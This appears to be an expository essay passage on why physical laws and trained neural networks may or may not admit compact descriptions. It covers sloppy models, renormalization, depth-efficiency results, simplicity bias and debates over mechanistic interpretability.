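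For example, the rule that gives all seven moves probability 1/7 has the same diffusion constant as a rule that never moves a particle by exactly two sites and gives each of the other five moves probability 1/5. Neither rule produces drift. After one step, an observer can easily tell them apart because the second rule leaves two sites empty. After 100 steps, the numbers of particles at the starting site differ by only about 0.04 per cent. The central limit theorem applies again here because a particle's position is the sum of many independent hops.

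Quinn and colleagues checked that this holds for more than one choice of parameters. They drew many hopping rules at random from those that conserve the number of particles and plotted each rule's predictions as a point. After one step, the points formed a blob that was about equally wide in every direction shown. With more steps, the blob flattened towards a two-dimensional sheet, on which each rule's position depends only on its drift and diffusion.

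### A magnet with thirteen parameters

The hopping model becomes simple because its fluctuations average out. A magnet's fluctuations don't average out at its critical temperature, because patches of aligned spins occur at every size. Machta and colleagues therefore also studied an Ising model at this temperature, with 64 × 64 spins and 13 parameters: the magnetic field and 12 couplings between each spin and others nearby. They simulated many thousands of configurations and calculated the Fisher information matrix, first for an observer who sees every spin, then for one who sees only the spins on the black squares of a checkerboard, then for one who sees half of those, and so on.

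With every spin visible, two eigenvalues are clearly larger than the other eleven, which are all of similar size. One of the two belongs to the magnetic field and the other to the combination of couplings that sets the distance from the critical temperature. As the observer loses sight of more spins, these two hardly shrink, but even the slowest of the rest to shrink halves each time half the spins disappear. The field and the temperature affect the overall magnetization and the typical size of the patches, which an observer can still see when many spins are hidden. Learning the remaining combinations requires seeing how individual neighbours line up.

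These results largely agree with renormalization. If rescaling lengths by b multiplies a parameter by b^y, the theory predicts that the eigenvalue of an irrelevant parameter changes by a factor of b^(2y−d), where d is the number of dimensions. But the paper's own analysis shows that the two accounts differ when y is between 0 and d/2, because the parameter grows under renormalization while its eigenvalue shrinks. The two-dimensional Ising model avoids this problem because the field has y = 15/8 and the temperature has y = 1.

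Since only two parameters remain, materials with nothing in common microscopically can obey the same law. Near its critical point, the Ising model also describes fluctuations in the density of a fluid turning from liquid to gas, and in the composition of a mixture of two liquids about to separate.

### The choice of questions

Neither model is sloppy to an observer who sees every detail. Describing the hopping model after one step takes all seven of its parameters, and describing the magnet spin by spin takes all thirteen. Machta and colleagues remark that the usual Ising model, which has only nearest-neighbour couplings, describes even a magnet poorly at the level of individual spins.

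So perhaps physics looks compressible because physicists ask questions that have compact answers. They report temperatures and magnetizations, and treat the positions of 10^23 atoms as what Wigner called initial conditions. Machta and colleagues add that no hierarchy should appear in experiments that measure one parameter at a time. Quinn and colleagues cite an analysis of a sloppy model of cell signalling, which found that a well-chosen, though rather large, set of experiments could in principle determine every parameter.

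But physicists didn't choose these questions freely. A millimetre of iron is about four million atoms wide. Over that range of scales, a parameter that shrinks as 1/b², like c₂ in the image model, falls by a factor of 16 trillion, so anyone who studies iron with hand-sized instruments will find that such parameters don't matter.

A coarse question can also require a long answer. Suppose that each site in the hopping model had its own random probabilities, with some sites favouring moves to the left and others moves to the right. Particles would gather wherever the sites on both sides pushed them inwards. To predict where the particles end up, an observer would have to know how the bias varies across the whole region, no matter how long they waited or how blurred their view. Three numbers suffice in the original model partly because symmetry gives every site the same rule.

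A model that isn't sloppy can also have a compact law. Seven numbers describe how any number of particles hop between any number of sites. The magnet has more than 10^1,233 possible configurations, and 13 numbers give the relative probability of each. If each of the 4,096 spins had its own 13 parameters, there would be 53,248 in total. Symmetry reduces these to 13 at any scale of observation, and only the final reduction from 13 to 2 depends on observing the magnet from a distance.

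The compactness of physics therefore depends partly on which questions physicists ask, but much more in some cases than in others. Fluid mechanics is short because nobody uses it to answer questions about molecules, whereas Newton's law of gravitation is short even though it gives the path of every body.

### Sloppiness without separate scales

In 2013, Machta and colleagues traced the sloppiness of their two models to the ratio between the scale of observation and the microscopic scale, but acknowledged that many other sciences have sloppy models without a clear gap between scales. In 2021, Quinn and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, wrote that the hierarchies they study "are not primarily due to a separation of scales". They suggest testing this by setting all the reaction rates in a sloppy model of a biological network to 1, so that nothing in it is inherently fast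 or slow; the model remains sloppy.

Another of their explanations is that the predictions are smooth. Suppose a model predicts a curve y(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + …, with every coefficient between −1 and 1, and that all measurements are made between t = −0.5 and t = 0.5. The terms from t¹⁰ onwards add up to less than 0.002, so the first ten coefficients determine every prediction to that accuracy, even if the model has thousands of parameters. The largest possible effect of each coefficient is half that of the one before, which produces the evenly spaced eigenvalues, on a logarithmic scale, that sloppy models show. A gap between fast and slow processes also produces a wide range of eigenvalues, but it doesn't explain why they are evenly spaced.

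This makes sloppiness weaker evidence for compact laws than it first seems. The argument from smoothness would apply to almost any gently varying curve, whatever produced it. Ten coefficients summarise one experiment, but they don't predict the result of a different one, such as adding a drug to the cell. The diffusion equation does predict the results of new experiments, because R, v and D keep their meaning for any starting arrangement of particles.

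The eigenvalues also depend on the choice of parameters. Changing the units of one parameter changes them, and at any given point some choice of parameters makes all the nonzero eigenvalues equal. To avoid this problem, Quinn and colleagues consider the set of all predictions a model can make and measure its width in different directions, which doesn't depend on the parameters chosen. In the models they examined, the widths also fell off in a roughly geometric sequence, so the hierarchy isn't just a result of how the parameters were chosen.

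Even so, a sloppy model may need all its parameters, because a modeler can ignore a narrow direction only if it is narrower than the accuracy required. The standard model of cosmology is sloppy in its predictions for the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. But astronomers have measured this radiation so precisely that the data determine every parameter.

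### Whether renormalization is a kind of learning

Renormalization repeatedly replaces many detailed variables with fewer summary variables, and a deep network seems to do something similar from layer to layer. In *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (2014), Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab derived a mapping between one form of renormalization and deep belief networks, an older type of network that learns from unlabelled data and summarises it in layers of hidden variables. If the mapping meant that such networks discard detail as physicists do, it would be a reason to expect short descriptions inside them.

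Lin and colleagues objected that renormalization has "little to do" with unsupervised learning. Physicists often call renormalization exact if it preserves the partition function Z = Σ e^(−H), the sum over all states that makes probabilities add up to 1, or equivalently the free energy, −ln Z. Lin and colleagues argue that preserving Z isn't enough, because Z is a single number and a network that learns without labels has to reproduce the probability of every state. They construct an example with hidden variables in which Z stays the same while the distribution of the visible variables changes from e^(−H(x)) to e^(−H(x)−K(x)), up to a constant factor, where K can be any function that varies with x.

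Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on “Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?”*, replied that they entirely agreed and had never claimed otherwise. Their mapping relies on a stronger requirement, the trace condition:

Σ_h e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every configuration v

Here v stands for the visible variables, h for the hidden ones, and T for the function that couples them. Under this condition, adding hidden variables doesn't change the distribution of the visible ones. The counterexample violates it because K isn't constant. They admitted that the misunderstanding might have come from a typographical error in the 2014 paper that presented the two conditions as equivalent. They didn't address the broader claim about renormalization and learning.

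In a later version of their paper, Lin and colleagues responded that meeting the trace condition isn't enough for a procedure to count as renormalization. If the condition holds, e^T is the probability of h given v, but the hidden variables may summarize the visible ones well or be independent of them. Schwab and Mehta are right that the counterexample doesn't affect their mapping, but the mapping doesn't show that a network keeps large-scale features and discards the rest.

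Lin and colleagues' deeper disagreement is that a physicist chooses which features to keep before renormalizing. The magnetization, for example, matters because it is the response to a magnetic field that an experimenter can vary. Unlabelled data have no such indication of what is a feature and what is noise. Lin and colleagues therefore regard renormalization as a special case of supervised learning, in which someone supplies the right answers. They make an exception for a method of approximating quantum states, because its built-in structure makes its solution a form of renormalization.

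On this view, a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs is like the physicist, because the labels determine which details it can ignore. A language model has no such labels, and training scores it on every token, the finest detail in the text. In the hopping model and the magnet, an observer who saw the finest detail needed all the parameters. Text could still have separate scales if distant passages affect the next token only through a few quantities, such as the topic or the language, but the nearby words would need a detailed description.

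## The case that trained networks inherit the structure of the world

A short series of simple steps may have produced a photograph or a text even when no short formula relates its pixels or words. Lin and colleagues base their case for deep networks on this possibility. If the best way to interpret data is to undo those steps one at a time, if a deep network can do this with few neurons, and if training favours simple solutions, then a trained network should contain a computation about as simple as the process that produced its data. Researchers who try to reverse-engineer networks also assume that humans could understand this computation once they found it.

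### Undoing the steps that produced the data

Lin and colleagues take their main example from cosmology. A few parameters, such as the density of dark matter, determine how strongly the density of the early universe varied on each scale. These variations determine the pattern of the cosmic microwave background. Radio noise from our galaxy adds to that pattern, and a satellite records mixtures of the resulting sky maps along with noise from its own receiver. For the Planck satellite, the five stages from the parameters to the satellite's recordings contained about 10, 10^4, 10^8, 10^9 and 10^12 numbers. In their deliberately simplified example for photographs, the choice between cat and dog influences the animal's colouring, shape and posture. These determine an image, which is then resized, shifted at random and placed on a random background.

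Call the stages y₀, y₁ and so on up to yₙ, where y₀ is what someone wants to know, yₙ is the data, and each stage depends only on the one before. A sufficient statistic is a summary of the data that keeps everything they reveal about some quantity. For tosses of a biased coin, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic for the bias, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. A minimal sufficient statistic is one that can be computed from any other, so it contains nothing superfluous. Let Tᵢ be the minimal sufficient statistic for stage yᵢ. Lin and colleagues prove that for every stage there is a function fᵢ such that

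Tᵢ = fᵢ(Tᵢ₊₁)

The proof starts from the fact that the data bear on yᵢ only through the next stage:

P(yᵢ|yₙ) = Σ P(yᵢ|yᵢ₊₁) P(yᵢ₊₁|yₙ)

where the sum runs over all possible values of yᵢ₊₁. The first factor doesn't involve the data, because for anyone who already knows yᵢ₊₁, the later stages add nothing about yᵢ. The second factor depends on the data only through Tᵢ₊₁. So Tᵢ₊₁ is also a sufficient statistic for yᵢ, and the minimal one, Tᵢ, can be computed from it. Applying this at every stage turns the whole inference into a chain of functions that runs from the data back to y₀.

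For example, suppose that cats have pointed ears 90 per cent of the time and dogs 30 per cent, that both animals are equally common, and that a photograph gives no other clue. An animal with pointed ears is then 75 per cent likely to be a cat, and one with floppy ears is 12.5 per cent likely to be. If the probability of pointed ears given the pixels is 0.8, the probability of a cat is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.125, or 0.625. Once the 0.8 is known, this last calculation doesn't require the photograph's million pixels.

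Working in stages can greatly reduce computation. In the cosmological example, the known methods for the four steps back take time proportional to n, n^1.5, n² and n³, where n is the number of inputs to that step. The cubic method comes last, when only 10^4 numbers remain, so it takes about 10^12 operations, ignoring constant factors. A cubic method would take 10^36 operations on the raw data.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that each backward step is easy, though. Multiplying two large primes is simple, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. The summaries can also be larger than the stages they summarise, because Tᵢ has to preserve the probability of every possible value of yᵢ. One number is enough for two kinds of ears, but a stage with 20 yes-or-no features has about a million combinations. Lin and colleagues therefore expect practical systems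 to use summaries that lose a little information to make the computation much simpler.

There is some evidence that real data have this layered structure. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* models data with random grammars, in which a sentence might split into a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and these into smaller parts, down to single words. For diffusion models, which generate images or text by gradually removing noise, the thesis predicts an abrupt change during that process, and experiments on both images and text showed this change. The thesis also shows that the number of examples needed to learn such a grammar grows only polynomially with the size of the data. But these grammars are simple, and a hierarchy with many levels can still need a long list of rules at each level.

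### What it costs to skip the steps

A network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can approximate any smooth function if it has enough neurons. It could therefore skip the intermediate steps, so the case for a layered computation depends on how many more neurons that would take.

Lin and colleagues calculate the cost for multiplying n numbers. In a single hidden layer, they use one neuron for every combination of plus and minus signs s₁, …, sₙ, and combine the outputs as

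(1/2ⁿ) Σ s₁s₂…sₙ σ(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ)

Flipping the sign s₁ leaves any term in the expansion of σ that doesn't contain x₁ unchanged but reverses its weight in the sum, so these terms cancel in pairs. The same is true for every other variable, so the lowest-order term that survives is the product of all n variables, up to a constant. If σ is the exponential function, the result is sinh(x₁)·sinh(x₂)·…·sinh(xₙ), which is close to the product when the inputs are small. For two numbers, this construction is the four-neuron gate described earlier.

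The method takes 2ⁿ neurons, and Lin and colleagues prove that no network with a single hidden layer of generic smooth neurons can manage with fewer. A deep network can multiply the numbers in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. For 32 numbers this takes 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 31 gates, or 124 neurons, compared with 4,294,967,296 in a single layer. (The paper gives the size of the deep network as about 4n and prints 160 for n = 32, but 4 × 32 is 128.)

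However, most of the reduction in neurons comes from adding one more layer. A network with two hidden layers can split the 32 numbers into eight groups of four. Each group takes 2⁴ = 16 neurons in the first hidden layer, or 128 in all, and multiplying the eight results takes 2⁸ = 256 in the second. The total is 384 neurons, about three times as many as in the five-layer tree. An efficient network therefore needs more than one hidden layer, but not one for every step in the process that generated its data.

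The multiplication gate doesn't work with ReLU neurons, but depth helps them too. A simple example illustrates a result by Matus Telgarsky, which Poggio (2025) cites in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*. Two ReLU neurons can compute a "tent", which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of an interval and falls back to 0 over the second. Feeding the output into another tent doubles the number of peaks. Twenty such layers, with 40 neurons in total, produce a zigzag of 1,048,576 straight segments. A single hidden layer gains at most one segment per neuron, so it would need about a million neurons to produce the same zigzag. However, few practical tasks resemble this zigzag, and Lin and colleagues themselves cite image classification experiments in which deeper networks weren't always better.

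Flattening can also hide a short description. For example, two layers might each have 100,000 neurons that only multiply by weights and add, with a 1 per cent chance that any possible connection exists. Together they would have about 200 million connections. Multiplying the two tables of weights merges the layers into one that computes the same thing but uses nearly all of its 10 billion possible connections. Someone who saw only the merged layer would have to discover that it factors into two sparse ones.

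### Functions built from small parts

*Why and When Can Deep* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2017) extends the argument beyond multiplication to any function composed of parts that each take few inputs. A function of eight inputs, for example, might combine them in pairs (x₁ with x₂, x₃ with x₄ and so on), then combine the four results in pairs, and then combine the last two. Each of the seven parts can be any smooth function of two variables.

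Their theorems give the number of neurons needed to reach an accuracy ε, where m is the number of times the functions can be differentiated:

shallow: N = O(ε^(−n/m))

deep: N = O((n − 1) ε^(−2/m))

The O omits constant factors. If we ignore them, take m = 2 and aim for an accuracy of 0.1, eight inputs require 10,000 neurons in a shallow network and 70 in a deep one. With 32 inputs, the numbers are 10^16 and 310. The first formula's exponential growth with the number of inputs is known as the curse of dimensionality. Approximating an arbitrary smooth function of 32 variables is like measuring it on a 32-dimensional grid, whereas each part of a composed function needs only a two-dimensional grid.

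This comparison gives the deep network an advantage, because it gets its better rate from being wired to contain the function's own tree. The first rate is the best possible when the function is known only to be smooth. If nobody knows the tree, training has to find it. Errors can also grow as they pass up the tree. A bound in Poggio's paper shows that if each of ten successive steps can double an error in its input, the final error can be up to 1,023 times the error of a single step.

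Poggio and colleagues attribute the exponential advantage of convolutional networks to locality rather than to their use of the same weights at every position. This is right for the number of neurons, but repeating the weights also makes the network's description much shorter. A binary tree with 1,024 inputs has 1,023 parts on ten levels. Describing it takes 1,023 functions if all the parts differ, but only ten if the parts on each level are the same.

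In a 2025 paper that lists the language model GPT-5 below his name, Poggio went further and argued that practically every function of interest has this structure. He calls a function compositionally sparse if a polynomial number of parts, each with a small fixed number of inputs, can compute it. Polynomial here means growing no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. His theorem is that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse at any fixed precision. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, including Poggio, present a similar result in *Position* (2025) and conclude that the property is very likely present in all current learning problems.

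The proof uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each step depends only on the symbol in the current cell and the machine's internal state. A circuit can therefore represent the whole calculation, with one layer for each step and gates that each have at most three inputs. A careful construction for a calculation of T steps needs on the order of T log T gates, or roughly 20 million for a million steps. Replacing each gate with a small group of neurons turns the circuit into a deep network.

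Because the theorem covers so much, it gives little reason to expect compact laws. A program that looks up its answer in a list of a million exceptions is also efficient, and therefore compositionally sparse. So is a bag of heuristics, meaning many narrow rules that each apply to some inputs and whose contributions add up to the answer. Sparsity limits how many inputs each part has, but the parts can all be different. When the circuit comes from a short program, its 20 million gates repeat the same few rules. A circuit of 20 million unrelated gates would be just as sparse, but describing it would require listing them all.

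### Whether training can find the parts

The results so far show that an efficient network exists for certain functions. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't mean a network can learn them, and cite a 1986 result by Goldreich and colleagues. The result assumes that some functions, called one-way functions, are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist. If so, no efficient algorithm can learn every polynomial-size circuit from examples of inputs and outputs alone, and some functions therefore have a small deep network that no practical training method will find.

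The ones that training can find often provide clues along the way. Suppose that every input is +1 or −1 and the target is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The output is correlated with x₁ by itself, so training can detect x₁ first. It can then add one variable to learn x₁x₂, and another to learn x₁x₂x₃. Danhofer and colleagues call these staircase functions and cite a proof that a specialised network, trained layer by layer, can learn them in polynomial time. A product of 20 inputs has no such steps. Someone who knows 19 of them can still only guess the output, so training can't detect a smaller group of variables first.

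Intermediate results in the training data can supply the missing steps. Danhofer and colleagues cite Eran Malach's 2023 theorem that, for every efficiently computable function, there is a training set from which even a very simple next-token predictor can learn it. The training set contains the steps of the calculation as well as the answer. For the product of 20 inputs, it would list the running product after each input, and each line would be easy to learn from the one before. A textbook that works through a sum gives a language model the same kind of data. The amount of a function's structure that a network can learn therefore depends on how much of the working its data includes.

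In *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024) studied how many examples this kind of learning takes. In one of their test problems, the first step condenses 15 numbers to three, and the second turns those three into 20. The first step is very smooth, with eight derivatives, and the second is rougher, with two. Their bound for a single function implies that a learner that treats the problem as one rough function of 15 variables needs about 27 times as much data to halve the squared error. The factor is about 4 for the first step alone and a little over 3 for the second. In their experiments, the error of deep networks fell faster with more data than the error of shallow networks.

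Their proof assumes that training reaches the best possible solution, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network. Their bound on the error was also about ten million times too high, although it fell at roughly the right rate as the data grew. The training they analyse penalises large weights as well as errors on the examples. The penalty on large weights is a rough counterpart of the penalty on a model's length that basic training lacks.

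### A preference for simple functions

Even without such a penalty, a network may favour simple functions because far more settings of its weights produce them. The physicist Ard Louis and his colleagues at Oxford study the parameter-function map, which matches each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with it. A network with randomly chosen weights computes a given function with probability equal to the share of settings that produce it.

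*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports an experiment with a network that has seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. A function of these inputs is a table of 128 yes-or-no answers, so there are 2^128 possible functions, and the network's 2,001 weights can express almost all of them. When the weights were random, every function that came up with high probability had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which means that its answers, written as a string, can be compressed well by referring back to earlier patterns. When the researchers trained the network on target functions of varying complexity, it made more errors on unseen inputs for the more complex targets.

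The follow-up study, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2025. According to an article from the University of Oxford, it found that the probability of a random network computing a given function falls exponentially with the function's complexity, at just the rate that offsets the growing number of functions. About 2^K functions have a complexity of K bits, and each has a probability of around 2^(−K), apart from a constant factor. A random network is therefore roughly as likely to compute some function of 20 bits as some function of 100 bits, even though there are 2^80 times as many 100-bit functions.

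An idealised calculation shows why this bias helps a network to predict. If complexity runs from 1 to 128 bits and each level is equally likely, each level has a probability of 1/128. The 2^20 functions with a complexity of 20 bits share that equally, so each has a probability of 2^(−27). If one of these is the right function and the learner sees m of its 128 answers, the right function fits them all, while each other function fits by luck with a probability of about 2^(−m). The probability of the right function then rises to about 1/(1 + 2^(27−m)), or 99.9 per cent after 37 answers. A learner that picks functions according to these probabilities can then fill in the other 91 answers. Without the bias, it could infer nothing about those 91 from the 37 it had seen. The calculation ignores functions that closely resemble the right one, which would fit more often than by luck.

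The strength of the bias matters too. If a function's probability halved with every two bits of complexity instead of every one, complicated functions would dominate, and the same certainty would take 86 answers. The Oxford researchers tested this with activation functions (the nonlinear functions inside neurons) that can make a network behave chaotically. The altered networks were still strongly biased toward simple functions, but a slight departure from the original bias made them far worse at learning simple functions from examples. The effect also appeared in other learning tasks.

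The networks do no better than guessing when averaged over all Boolean functions. Their success depends on the target being simple, and Louis suggests that their bias toward simple functions "must mirror something deep about the structure of the natural world". But the bias is already present when the weights are random, before the networks have seen any data, so they can't have inherited it from the world. It comes from the architecture, and problems in the world suit it. Louis also says that a general preference for simplicity is too broad to explain why one architecture does better than another on particular data, so he looks to more specific biases, such as the way convolutional networks treat every position in an image alike.

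This evidence is limited. A table of 128 answers is tiny compared with the function a language model computes, and Lempel-Ziv complexity is only a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* notes that the bias breaks down for some settings and activation functions, though not ones engineers typically use.

More importantly, the bias concerns the function a network computes, not its mechanism. For example, a network computes the function that always answers "no" whenever the constant in its last layer is negative enough, almost regardless of the other 2,000 weights. This function is probable because those weights can take almost any values, and in a typical network that computes it they look random. A network can therefore compute a simple function through a tangled mechanism, and nothing in the parameter-function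 map favours tidier mechanisms among networks that compute the same function.

### Whether people could understand the result

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithms a network's weights carry out. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) justify this work by arguing that trained networks inherit the structure of the world. On their account, natural laws make the world compressible, so training data sampled from it are compressible too, and a network predicts new cases well to the extent that it has learned this structure. They conclude that the internal computations of a network that predicts well already amount to an explanation, which researchers can try to extract. The extracted explanation has to match what happens in each layer, not just reproduce the outputs.

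This argument requires both that structure exists inside the network and that people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the second assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge and belongs to a certain class of complexity. The weak form holds that they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which play a part in the computation but can't be translated into terms humans understand.

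They don't argue that the principle is true, and they leave it to others to define the class of complexity. They claim that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least its weak form is true. They do offer an analogy with computers. A universal Turing machine can simulate every other Turing machine, and perhaps some minds can likewise understand any explanation of a given class, with enough time, good explanations and external memory.

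The analogy shows that the principle implies little about length. A person with pencil and paper could in theory work through any network's calculation, but reading seven billion weights at one per second would take 222 years. If humans could understand each of a million rules but had no shorter account of the whole, the principle would hold for a network without a compact law. Conversely, a network could have a very short description in concepts alien to humans. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that networks sometimes memorise answers or use "bags of faulty heuristics", though they cite other cases where researchers have found genuine algorithms.

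The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, offers a reason to expect few alien concepts. It starts from the separation of scales. In most physical systems, only a little information about any one part matters to things far from it. To predict how one gear will affect a distant one, one needs the first gear's speed and number of teeth, but not the positions of its atoms. According to the hypothesis, a wide range of learners will therefore arrive at the same summaries, including many concepts that humans use. In the model of hopping particles, for instance, anyone predicting how the particles spread over many steps has to track something equivalent to the diffusion constant.

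If this hypothesis is right, a network's concepts come from the world rather than from accidents of training, and people should recognise many of them. The argument is strongest for networks that must predict large-scale or distant events. It is weaker for language models, which must also predict details that have no effect further on. The hypothesis covers only the quantities a network represents, not the rules that connect them. Two networks could both represent the temperature of a gas, but one might calculate the pressure by multiplying the temperature by a constant, while the other used a different rule for each of a thousand temperature ranges.

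## The case that training has compact laws but the trained network does not

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a short list of rules could describe what a capable network has learned. A few pages of code can specify a network's architecture (how its layers fit together), its objective (the score that training improves) and its learning rule (how the examples change the weights). But most of the information in the trained weights comes from the world, and they argue that much of the world is made up of peculiarities that don't follow from any rule. So a short training procedure may produce weights that can't be described both briefly and meaningfully.

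Researchers' papers already separate what can be stated compactly from what cannot. The papers that introduced AlexNet, a network that recognises photographs, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, give the architecture, objective and learning rule as short equations and recipes, but can only state where the data came from. Lillicrap and Kording remark that a person who heard the contents of all the images and their labels read aloud still wouldn't understand them as a whole.

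### Rules with a long tail

A player who follows three rules will never lose at tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a comparable list for Go, although people have long tried to condense the game into instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that there are 10^1600 reasonably probable games of Go, based on 800 moves with 100 possibilities each. Specifying one of these games takes about 5,300 bits, and a rule that excludes half of them reduces that number by only one bit.

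A large number of possible games doesn't rule out a short description of perfect play, though. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. However large the heaps, the winning strategy is to write their sizes in binary and always leave an even number of 1s in every column. Even Go has a short program for perfect play, which tries every possible continuation, but no computer could finish running it.

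The argument therefore also assumes that Go's useful rules are heavy-tailed, meaning that after any small number of rules, the rest still hold a lot of information about how to play better. Suppose that each rule in a ranked list helps half as much as the one before. The first ten then provide 99.9 per cent of the total benefit. If the list instead has a million rules and rule number k helps 1/k as much as the first, the first ten provide only 20 per cent, and the first thousand 52 per cent. Sloppy models resemble the first list, because the influence of their parameter combinations falls off roughly geometrically. If a network's rules resemble the second list, any short summary of the network will perform badly. Lillicrap and Kording assert this pattern for Go but don't measure it.

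Lillicrap and Kording cite measurements from distillation, in which engineers train a small network to imitate a larger one. Image-recognition networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, couldn't readily be reduced below about 100,000 parameters. At sixteen bits each, those parameters take up 200 kilobytes, about as much as the text of a short book, but people can't read them as they would read a book. Lillicrap and Kording add that a system with many abilities should be harder to compress than a specialist. This is partly right, since a program that plays Go and recognises objects can't be shorter than the shortest program that plays Go. But the two abilities may share parts, so the combined description can be shorter than the two separate ones together.

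They also reject the comparison with a gas. Temperature and pressure describe a gas well because its atoms are identical and their past soon stops affecting them, whereas each brain cell may be unique and have a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. The weights of a trained network also differ from one another and keep traces of early training. Such differences matter because three numbers described the hopping particles only as long as every site had the same rule. But this objection applies to averages that treat all the weights alike. Another choice of variables could still give a shorter description, as the gravitational field did for Newton's law.

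Lillicrap and Kording would judge a language for describing trained networks by whether a programmer could use it to write a powerful image recogniser directly in high-level code, without training. They don't rule this out, and they suggest that researchers also look for ways to prove it impossible.

### Language, minds and edge cases

Ten years earlier, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, made a related argument about language in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), whose title is a reply to Wigner's. They thought physics envy was a mistake for anyone who studies people. They noted that an informal and incomplete grammar of English runs to over 1,700 pages, and advised their field to stop aiming for elegant theories and embrace complexity.

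Their evidence came from speech recognition and machine translation. At the time, both relied on huge tables of short word sequences, called n-grams. In its simplest form, such a model predicts a fifth word from the previous four by counting:

P(w₅ | w₁w₂w₃w₄) = count(w₁w₂w₃w₄w₅) / count(w₁w₂w₃w₄)

Simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. Translation systems memorised phrases and added general rules only where these worked better than the memorised phrases, for example in handling dates and numbers. Halevy and colleagues report that throwing away rare events was almost always a bad idea, because the individually rare events in the heavy tail can be frequent as a group.

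Part of their argument has not held up. They warned that abstract representations with no counterpart in words are hard to learn and tend to lose information, but neural language models rely on such representations and have replaced the phrase tables. A modern model also cannot be a table of all its training text. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, or about a ninth of a bit per word if it trains on a trillion words. It has to learn patterns or lose most of the text, which suggests that language has more general structure than the phrase tables captured.

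Sutton (2019) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Bitter Lesson* from the history of AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, and each time, general methods that used far more computation eventually won. Sutton infers that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that engineers should build in only the methods that can find this complexity, not simple ways of thinking about space, objects and symmetries. But he also says that modern vision networks use convolution and certain kinds of invariances, which amounts to building in a symmetry. His examples show that hand-written rules lost to learning, but not how many rules the winning programs contain.

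In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a commentary for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue against reverse-engineering networks because an explanation short enough for a person to understand probably couldn't capture how the model works. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. A person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so the explanation would have to be about a billion times shorter than the model. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have made the model itself far smaller.

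An explanation of a trained network as long as a 1,700-page grammar, which takes up about five megabytes, would be useful to specialists and still 200,000 times shorter than a terabyte of weights. A short explanation also does not always lead to a small network, because a short rule can take too long to run, as in the Game of Life.

Their argument from edge cases is stronger. Compressing a model keeps its main features and loses the unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie. Description length measures how much is lost. Suppose that a rule of 100 bits gives the right yes-or-no answer for 99 per cent of a million inputs. Listing which 10,000 inputs are exceptions takes about 81,000 bits. The rule and the list together are twelve times shorter than a table of a million answers, but the rule is only about a thousandth of the description. Reporting only the rule therefore explains most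 of the model's behaviour but leaves out nearly all the information needed to reproduce it exactly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott still leave room for short descriptions. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual neurons and circuits, much as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule. This approach depends on a separation of scales inside the network.

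### The floor set by stored facts

Stored facts put a lower limit on the length of any complete description of a language model. Suppose a model can recite a million random ten-digit numbers. Each takes 33 bits, so a complete description of the model must include about 33 million bits for the numbers alone. A better theory of neural networks couldn't reduce this, because no code can shorten most strings.

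Researchers can measure how much a network is able to store by training it on random strings, then comparing how many bits a receiver needs to recover those strings with and without the network's predictions. The difference, divided by the number of weights, is the network's capacity in bits per weight. For example, if a receiver needs 1 billion bits without the network and 250 million with it, the network stores 750 million bits. If it has 500 million weights, that is 1.5 bits per weight.

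The minimum length of a network's description depends on what the network actually stores, and capacity is only the upper limit on that. A network trained on ordinary text may use much of its capacity for general rules. For example, if a model with seven billion weights holds just one bit of patternless fact per weight, its complete description can't be shorter than seven billion bits, or nearly 300,000 pages of text. That rules out a one-page description, but it is only a sixteenth of the length of the weights.

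How much an intelligent system needs to know is also uncertain. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 categories of objects, and guess that they know at least a few bytes about each, possibly megabytes. The total is 120 kilobytes at four bytes per category and 30 gigabytes, or 250,000 times as much, at one megabyte per category.

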